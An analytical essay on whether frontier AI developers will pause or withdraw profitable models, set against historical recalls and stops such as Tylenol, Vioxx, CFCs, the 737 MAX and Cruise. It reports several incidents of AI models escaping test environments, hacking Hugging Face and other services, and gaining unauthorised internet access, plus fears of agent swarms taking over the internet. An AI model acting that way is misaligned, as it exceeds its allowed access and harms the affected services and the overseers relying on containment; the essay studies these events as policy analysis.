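Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, gave up more but took longer. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to one of its chatbots, and his mother sued that October. The company added warnings and a more restricted model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. Its chief executive said they made up fewer than a tenth of its users. By then the company faced several lawsuits and possible legislation, so keeping these users had also become expensive.

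### After the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

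OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for customers. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on 18 August. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

ChatGPT stayed on sale during the pause, which limited the lost revenue. OpenAI's revenue was about $37 million a day higher in that quarter than in the one before. If the pause had delayed all of this growth by two weeks, quarterly revenue would have been about $500 million lower. That estimate is probably too high, since much of the growth came from models and price cuts that the pause did not affect. Closing every product for the same two weeks would have cost about $1.5 billion.

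At about the same time, OpenAI applied its written safety rules to Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and would slow its development until suitable safeguards were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

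Astra was on sale by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that people were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI turned these customers away because it lacked the chips to serve them.

In the same month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent being trained on a search task found a gap in the company's restrictions on internet access. The agent had reached public chatbot services, which exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI later said it had paused "at a real competitive cost".

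In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during security tests. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's pause. But on 1 September, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped some work after the incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, its own tests for a short time, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September.

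Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams paused new features. The feature pause may have cost Anthropic more than the training pauses, because new features help win customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

The need to keep staff gave both companies a reason to take such steps. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. Keeping researchers can make up for part of what a company loses by pausing. Freedman also expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts last.

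### The OpenAI board crisis

Employees can also make it very hard for a board to act against their wishes. In November 2023, OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company. On Friday 17 November, four of the non-profit's six board members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chairman of the board and resigned the same day.

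By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

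OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and the shares might have become worthless if the company had collapsed. The sale went ahead after he returned.

Money only partly explains the staff's reaction. Early employees had much larger stakes than new ones, yet nearly everyone signed. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to accept its decision. Some may have signed because their colleagues did. Microsoft's offer would also have let them keep working together on the same technology, so threatening to leave was fairly safe.

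The board was trying to remove Altman, not to shut down a model. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was not caused by worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of the context.

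The crisis is therefore indirect evidence about shutdowns. It suggests that if a board threatens a company's value, the people it needs to run the company may revolt, whatever the board's reasons. According to the *New York Times*, Toner told executives during the crisis that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But if most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work there, so closing OpenAI would have done little to slow AI development.

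### Written promises to pause

Developers have also promised in writing to hold back models they can't make safe. These promises have changed since 2023, and exceptions based on what rivals do have become more important.

| Text | When the company would hold back | Exception for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Whenever its models outran the safeguards its policy required | Only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
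| Anthropic, October 2024 | When a model reached a set level of ability without the required safeguards | It might lower the safeguards if a rival reached that level without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | While it had a significant lead and clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up | Without such a lead, only narrower commitments apply |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | None |
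| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a "high" capability model, or development of a "critical" one, without sufficient safeguards | It might relax requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if it could not meet the safety standard for a more capable model, it would stop scaling up until it could, with an exception for a global emergency. The 2024 version kept this structure but replaced that exception with one for ordinary competition. Anthropic reasoned in a footnote that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic would add only a little to it. The company said it would then acknowledge the overall risk publicly and urge the American government to regulate.

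In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred that the company respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance. PC Gamer quotes the policy's argument that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

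Suppose Anthropic has a two-month lead and needs five months to make a model safe. The 2023 text would commit it to waiting all five months. The 2026 text would commit it to waiting less than two, because the promise to delay ends when the lead stops being significant, before it disappears. The new promise constrains Anthropic least when the race is close, which is also when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

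OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, changed in a similar way in 2025, when OpenAI added an exception with conditions. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

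The argument about rivals has some merit, because a halt achieves much less if customers and the danger both move to another company, as the earlier illustration showed. But each developer can make the same argument about the others. If one company weakens its safeguards, a second may use its own exception to follow, and a third can then point to both. All three would end up near the standard of the least careful, even if each would have preferred a stricter one.

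OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case of a written promise slowing a developer down. In August, the company said its framework required it to slow the model's development, though no customer or court had forced it to. The effect was modest. The model was on sale about five weeks later, and nobody outside the company knew when it would otherwise have been released.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the revision on the day the company described its training pause. OpenAI said it wanted the rules to cover more of the training process, which would make them stricter. But Anthropic's revision in February had removed a promise that could have become expensive, and a company that can rewrite its rules at any time can do so when they are about to hurt its interests.

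### Calls for everyone to slow down

In 2026, the leaders of the main developers began to ask for the whole industry to slow down. Gizmodo reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a memo similar to Anthropic's June statement in favour of a slowdown about a week after it came out. In early September, Altman was still telling Axios that AI had "gone better than people thought", but about a week later he talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

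On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever other developers did. Altman and Musk welcomed the essay.

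On 22 November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI models. He suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own scores for the first time (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold of ability. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

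In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei was asking for the AI race to slow down while his company, Anthropic, was winning it. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but did not want the industry to regulate itself.

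A joint slowdown could even be profitable. In the earlier illustration, a model that leased for $8 an hour would lose $7 billion if a better one replaced it after six months, but would make $6 billion if all developers agreed to wait a year between models. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage". So a developer's support for a general slowdown is weak evidence of what it would give up for safety.

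Companies with high fixed commitments might still lose from an agreement. Anthropic's investors expect rapid growth, and both companies have promised enormous sums for chips on the assumption that better models will bring in more money. The leaders may also sincerely want a rule that happens to suit them. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described a call that was already gaining support outside the companies. Employees had also joined, and Constantin counts 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other companies who backed a similar appeal in July.

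### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer gives better evidence of its intentions when it slows down alone. Mowshowitz did not expect Anthropic to do so when he read its prospectus in October 2026. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. On that reading, a slowdown would interrupt the work the company's future depends on.

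A month later, Anthropic did slow down alone, at least briefly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps the company was already taking. It had postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's behaviour, and that its current models stayed on sale. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

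*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved in the previous months.

A six-week training delay could cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion in revenue over a quarter if it pushed back all of the company's growth by six weeks. This assumes revenue keeps growing as it did between the second and third quarters, when it rose by $5.4 billion, or about $59 million a day. Closing its products for six weeks would cost $7.7 billion, starting immediately. A training delay would reduce revenue only from the date the new model would have gone on sale, and the company might make up some of the time before then.

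Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced the delay, a gain of $105 billion even if the company is valued at its original offer price. Some investors may have thought that a safer company would face fewer lawsuits and lighter regulation. Others may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but it suggests that a developer can announce a short delay without frightening its shareholders.

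The timing makes the decision harder to interpret. Anthropic announced the delay on November 30, 11 days after its shares began trading, and the money from its share offering made six weeks easier to afford. Outsiders also have no independent record of its original schedule, so they can't tell whether a lack of chips or technical problems would have caused some of the delay anyway.

Mowshowitz was therefore wrong if he meant that Anthropic would accept no delay on its own, but six weeks is too short to refute his broader reading. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, though the Associated Press reported that he told readers the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants a law that makes developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait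 on its own, less than a quarter as long. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

### Costly stops and missing records

Developers have acted fastest when they could give customers something else to use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. They have also accepted weeks-long pauses in training that probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is more restraint than one would expect from the simplest version of the profit argument. In these cases, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose to leave its customers without its main product because of a safety problem.

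That may be because no incident has yet called for such a step. The Hugging Face hack involved unreleased models, so pausing research was a more direct remedy than closing ChatGPT. The developers' willingness to withdraw a profitable model remains largely untested. The largest regular income either company is known to have turned away came from customers Anthropic cut off for copying its models and breaking its other rules. Anthropic had a commercial reason to refuse their money.

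Any count of stops is also incomplete. If Anthropic had not published its account on 1 September, outsiders would have believed it kept training as normal that summer. Developers probably make many smaller stops that they never announce, such as cancelling a training run after a bad test, and counting these would make them look more cautious.

The record also leaves out cases where staff asked for a stop and executives refused. A refusal doesn't change a product's availability, and the company has good reason to keep it quiet. Outsiders usually learn of one only if an employee resigns and talks about it, or if something goes wrong and a court obtains the company's messages.

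## How did makers of other profitable products respond to evidence of harm?

Investigators and courts have obtained internal messages from several companies whose products hurt people, so we know more about how some makers of drugs, cars and aircraft decided whether to stop than we do about AI developers. The table compares six cases, including some that went well, because a list of scandals alone would make every company look reluctant to stop. All six cases are famous, and a company that quietly drops a product after a bad test seldom becomes famous, so companies in general may be more willing to stop than these were.

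| Case | Money at stake | First serious warning to stop | Who stopped it | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | 15–20% of the company's profits | 5 days | The company | $100 million for the recall, plus lost sales |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | Little revenue yet, but hopes of $50 billion a year | 22 days | California's regulator, then the company | The service never fully recovered, and its owner closed it |
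| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Boeing's best-selling airliner | 4½ months | Foreign regulators, then the American one | More than $18 billion |
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | No products yet | About a year | The scientists | Some experiments delayed by seven months or more |
| Vioxx, 2004 | $2.5 billion a year, about 11% of sales | 4½ years | The company | $26 billion of market value in a day |
| DuPont's CFCs, 1988 | $600 million a year, about 2% of sales | 14 years | The company and governments | Little, since dearer products replaced them |

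The time a company took to act is only a rough measure of its reluctance, because early evidence varied in strength. Tylenol's makers learned of several deaths on the first day, whereas DuPont's first warning was a theory about the upper atmosphere.

### Two early stops

On 30 September 1982, Johnson & Johnson learned that people in the Chicago area had died after taking its painkiller Tylenol. Someone had put cyanide in capsules after they left the factory, killing seven people. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) describes how the company's chairman, James Burke, soon favoured recalling all Extra-Strength capsules. The FBI advised against it because a recall would show the poisoner that he could cripple a large company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, feared that a recall would cause more anxiety than it relieved. After an apparent copycat poisoning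 in California, the FDA agreed on 5 October that all capsules had to be withdrawn, and the company recalled 31 million bottles.

The Tylenol recall cost Johnson & Johnson about $100 million before tax, mostly to buy back the bottles and ship them away. Tylenol's market share fell from 37 per cent to 7 per cent, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). The company announced new tamper-resistant packaging 43 days after the first deaths. Tylenol had regained its lead by the time another poisoning occurred in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling non-prescription capsules.

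Burke thought the decision would have been much harder if Tylenol had been a separate company. Johnson & Johnson made at least four-fifths of its profits from other products, and many of those depended on public trust. Before the poisonings, fewer than 1 per cent of consumers knew that it owned Tylenol. Within weeks, more than 47 per cent did, so a slow response could have damaged sales of its baby products too. The company could also offer customers tablets in exchange for their capsules. Because a criminal had caused the deaths, it could recall the capsules without admitting that it had made a bad product.

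In 1974, scientists paused some recombinant DNA research without evidence that it had harmed anyone. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, and some worried that they might create a bacterium that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer genes. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier.

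The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA research had careers and prizes at stake, but almost no revenue. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended. The research community was also small, and most of its American members depended on government grants, which an agency could withhold from anyone who ignored the rules. At the Asilomar conference, lawyers told the scientists they might be personally liable for an accident, which reportedly helped them agree.

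By the time of Asilomar, James Watson, who had signed the letter, was arguing that the pause should end. The feared bacteria never appeared, so the pause doesn't prove that stopping early prevents disasters. It does show that competitors can stop together on weak evidence when the stop is short, covers only some of their work and costs them little money. AI developers could have met those conditions more easily in 2016 than they can now.

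### Harm that only statistics reveal

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. In a trial published the following year, about 0.4 per cent of patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 per cent of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. According to NEJM Clinician, Merck's researchers attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out. But to account for the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent three in four heart attacks, whereas aspirin, which doctors prescribe for that purpose, prevents perhaps a quarter to a third.

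In September 2001, the FDA warned Merck for playing down the heart risks of Vioxx in its promotions. Sales kept growing, and ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx* reports that in the first quarter of 2004 they were 30 per cent higher than a year earlier. The decisive evidence came from a trial that Merck was running to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Each year, about 15 in 1,000 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with about 8 in 1,000 on a placebo. The difference appeared after 18 months of treatment.

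If a drug doubles a risk, it causes half of the cases among the people who take it, but doctors cannot tell which half. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a Vioxx patient's heart attack looked like any other, so only a comparison between large groups could reveal the harm.

Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx on 30 September 2004, when about two million people were taking it, though no regulator had ordered it to. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said that Merck could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but that patients had alternatives, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck gave up a very profitable product once the evidence of harm was clear. It had delayed earlier, while the evidence was uncertain, by choosing the explanation that let it keep selling the drug.

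Merck's market value fell by about $26 billion on news that it was withdrawing Vioxx, PBS (2004) reported. That was more than ten years of Vioxx sales, so investors must have been worried about lawsuits and the company's reputation as well as lost income. FDAnews' *Vioxx Recall Takes Toll on Merck Earnings* reported that by the end of the year, Merck faced about 575 lawsuits and had set aside a further $604 million for legal defence alone.

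Even so, waiting may have been profitable. Between the first trial's results and the withdrawal, Merck sold roughly $11 billion of Vioxx. In 2007, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims. In 2011, it agreed to pay another $950 million to settle U.S. Department of Justice allegations, including that its representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's safety for the heart. The two payments equal a little over half of the sales. Manufacturing costs, legal fees and damage to Merck's other business could still have turned the gain into a loss, but the prospect of such payments years later was evidently not enough to make Merck stop selling Vioxx in 2000.

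DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), had even less to fear from the courts. CFCs are gases that were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists proposed that they would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Losing ozone would cause more skin cancer decades later, but no patient could trace a tumour to one company's gas.

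DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it would decide for itself whether the research had done so. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why the company then spent years resisting regulation. When American customers and regulators turned against CFCs in spray cans, European producers kept selling them for that use, and American manufacturers lost about a fifth of the world market. DuPont had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the rest cost too much. It stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s, partly because new official reports had lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent.

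In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no one had predicted. The next year DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. By then CFCs earned it little profit, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. It planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand with one family of substitutes. If it had sold 40 per cent as much gas at five times the price, its revenue would have doubled from $600 million to $1.2 billion a year. But customers would pay these prices only if they could no longer buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict every company's production.

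In early March 1988, Du Pont's chairman still refused three senators' request that the company honour its old promise, saying that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Within three weeks, after an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over populated areas, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. American CFC production stopped at the end of 1995.

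DuPont said the new findings had changed its mind and that nobody had discussed money in the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont made the important choice in 1986, when it saw that it could earn more from CFC substitutes. On their account, science and profit were both necessary. The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped because many electronics firms switched to cleaning with water and Congress taxed the gains from scarce CFCs, but the company had committed itself by then.

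### Carrying on after an accident

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had obtained the American regulator's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes testimony from the head of a pilots' union that Boeing had wanted the aircraft to feel like older 737s so that airlines would save on training.

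Boeing had a lot to lose from a grounding, because the MAX was its best-selling jet and 737s made up 580 of the 806 airliners it delivered in 2018. After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration maintained that trained pilots could deal with the fault. Boeing did not mention that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulation and had called the result "catastrophic". In late November, Boeing representatives told American Airlines pilots that they expected to fix the software in about six weeks. The fix was still unfinished fifteen weeks later, when a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

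The FAA could have grounded the aircraft at any time. In December 2018, its analysts had estimated that without a correction there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's working life, but its head of aviation safety told congressional staff that he had not known of the analysis. The day after the second crash, the agency declared the MAX fit to fly, saying it had no data on which to act. China grounded the aircraft that day and Europe the next. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blame the agency, which they say had grown too close to the company it regulated. But an agency without such ties would also behave this way if it waited for conclusive data before grounding an aircraft.

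U.S. airlines could not fly passengers on the 737 MAX again until the end of 2020, and by January of that year Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. An earlier grounding would also have been expensive, because the software needed the same repairs. But Boeing would have had fewer aircraft to repair, and 157 people would not have died in the second crash. Boeing had counted on fixing the software quickly, which put off the cost of a grounding by only four and a half months.

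Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had far less income to protect. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. The day after the accident, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had fixed the fault. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify doing so. They could cite more than five million miles of driving without another injury to a pedestrian. But every car ran the same software, so any of them could make the same mistake in the same situation.

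A month later, Cruise had an update that would have kept the car still. In all its years under GM, Cruise took in less than $500 million in revenue and lost more than $10 billion, according to KQED. Even if all of that revenue had come in a single year, a month's halt would have cost about $40 million in fares. Cruise had more to gain from growth. It was trying to expand into other cities, and GM's chief executive had said the business could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*. A company with almost no income to lose can still resist a halt because it fears slowing its growth.

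Before Cruise met its main regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew that one of its driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian. Staff at those meetings tried to play a video that showed the dragging, and planned not to describe it themselves. Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned what the regulators had missed. Press staff went on telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. California's motor vehicle department learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then halted its driverless cars everywhere and later cut its staff by 24 per cent.

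A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement, but no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. Stanford CIS (2024) pointed out that the lawyers were still reading documents and had been unable to interview some staff. Ten months after the review, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

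GM promised for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would return (Mathews 2024), but stopped funding them in December 2024. It cited the cost, the long development time and growing competition (Wessling 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). Cruise had lost its permit largely because of what it failed to tell the regulator, and losing the permit took away much of its chance to catch up with competitors. We don't know whether Cruise would have survived if it had been more candid.

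### What separated quick stops from slow ones

The best predictor of how quickly these companies acted is how easily people could see the harm and identify its cause. Johnson & Johnson acted in days, when the link to the capsules was obvious. Merck took years to act on a risk that only trials could reveal, and DuPont took even longer to act on one that would mostly hurt people in the future. Boeing is the main exception. Everyone could see that an airliner had crashed, but Boeing held out by blaming the pilots. A second crash in similar circumstances made that explanation much harder to believe.

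It is also easier to withdraw a harmful product when there is a substitute, particularly one that the same company sells. Johnson & Johnson could offer tablets in place of Tylenol capsules, and DuPont turned against CFCs when it expected to profit from their replacements. Patients could replace Vioxx with a competitor's painkiller, which made it easier for them to stop taking it but was worse for Merck. Boeing had no comparable new aircraft to offer airlines in place of the MAX.

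Regulators had a mixed record. California's regulators stopped Cruise within about three weeks of the accident, but the FAA was among the last to ground the MAX, and the FDA at first discouraged the Tylenol recall. A legal power to order a stop achieves little if the regulator depends on the company for information or is unwilling to act on it. It can even give a company that fears suspension more reason to leave out the worst part when reporting an accident. Boeing's case suggests that having several regulators is one remedy. China grounded the MAX without needing the FAA's agreement, which made the FAA's position harder to defend.

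A product's share of company income only partly explains how quickly its maker stopped selling it. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, yet DuPont took the longest to stop. Tylenol was much more important to Johnson & Johnson, which stopped selling the capsules within a week. Part of the reason is that Johnson & Johnson expected to sell them again within months, whereas DuPont was deciding whether to leave a market for good. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a product's share of income from the effect of whether the company expected to sell it again. Still, a company with other profitable products has more business to protect by stopping and can more easily survive the loss.

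Liability came too late to change most of these decisions. Merck paid its largest settlement seven years after the first trial, and nobody could have sued DuPont over a particular case of skin cancer. Lawsuits can also discourage companies from withdrawing a product, since every customer then learns that something may be wrong with it. American courts try to reduce this effect by generally refusing to treat a later repair or withdrawal as proof of earlier fault, but they can't do much about the publicity.

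### Where AI stands

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm with a clear cause | Tylenol | Vioxx, CFCs | Mixed: break-ins by agents leave records, but effects on health or opinions are hard to trace |
| A substitute the owner can sell | Tylenol, and CFCs from 1986 | 737 MAX | Good, unless older models have the same fault |
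| A regulator able and willing to order a stop | Cruise | 737 MAX in the United States | Uneven: governments have blocked some services, but rely heavily on developers for information |
| Other income to fall back on | Tylenol | 737 MAX | Poor for OpenAI and Anthropic, good for Google and Meta |
| Liability that arrives in time | Perhaps recombinant DNA | Vioxx, CFCs | Uncertain: families have sued, but large or diffuse harms are untested |
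| A stop that takes effect at once | Cruise | CFCs already in refrigerators | Very good for leased models, very poor for published weights |

The last row shows AI's greatest advantage, which is that a developer can switch off a leased model at once, for everyone or for a single country. Johnson & Johnson had to collect millions of bottles, and old refrigerators kept leaking CFCs long after production ended. In March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of an order from the data protection authority, and restored it four weeks later. This shows that a stop is technically easy, but Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a stop that hurt its business.

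A false alarm also does less damage to a company that can quickly return its product to use. Merck could hardly have withdrawn Vioxx for a month while it investigated the heart attacks, because doctors would have moved their patients to another drug and remembered the safety concern. Chatbot users may barely notice if the developer switches back to the previous model for a few weeks. This works only if the previous model is safe, and a fault that comes from a shared training method could affect both.

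Developers could also detect statistical harm much faster than Merck did. They already give different versions of a model to different users to see which they prefer. If a new version doubled the rate of some mental health crisis from 1 to 2 users in every 10,000 per month, a developer with a million users on each version would see about 100 cases in one group and 200 in the other within a month, far too large a difference to be chance. The developer would have to be willing to look for these crises and able to recognise them from conversations, and it would miss those that users never mention. It also holds the evidence, as Cruise did with its video, so outsiders may see only the part it shows them.

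Other harms from AI would come without an early warning. In each of the commercial cases, the owner received a warning while most of the damage was still avoidable, even if it misread it. A dangerous AI system could do irreversible damage the first time it failed. The 737s shared a fault, but the conditions that triggered it arose on one plane at a time. Thousands of copies of a model could receive the same malicious instruction, or make the same mistake, at about the same time. Being able to switch off every copy within a minute would protect a developer only if it noticed the problem in time.

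The Tylenol comparison is also weak because Johnson & Johnson could lose Tylenol and remain a large, profitable company. Anthropic depends on its newest models for most of its revenue, so withdrawing them would be more like the grounding of Boeing's planes than the Tylenol recall. Google is closer to Johnson & Johnson, since it has advertising income and other products whose reputation a dangerous model could damage.

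In the late 1970s, DuPont and other American producers of CFCs gave up part of their market while European producers kept selling. An AI developer would be in the same position if it went back to an older model while its rivals kept offering their newest. DuPont supported a phase-out of CFCs only when it expected the same limits to apply to its competitors.

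## Which laws and ownership rules change the calculation?

An owner that cares only about its own money turns a model off only if it expects the model's harm to cost it more than a halt would in lost profit, continuing bills and lasting damage to its business. Laws and ownership rules can change either side of this comparison, or who makes it. Fines and damages raise the owner's expected loss from harm. A cash reserve makes the cost of a halt easier to bear, and a regulator with the power to stop a model doesn't need the owner's agreement. Disclosure rules change little by themselves, but the other measures depend on them, because nobody can fine, sue or stop a developer over a model they don't know about.

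### Disclosure of internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in late 2025 and cover large frontier developers. The European Union's code of practice sets out how developers can comply with its AI Act. The table shows what these rules require for models used internally, mostly as Kwon and Casper described them in January 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
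|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | General description of safety processes; detailed report once a model is on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 2 to 15 days |
| Register of developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | No, but developers must notify the authorities of their largest models |
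| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

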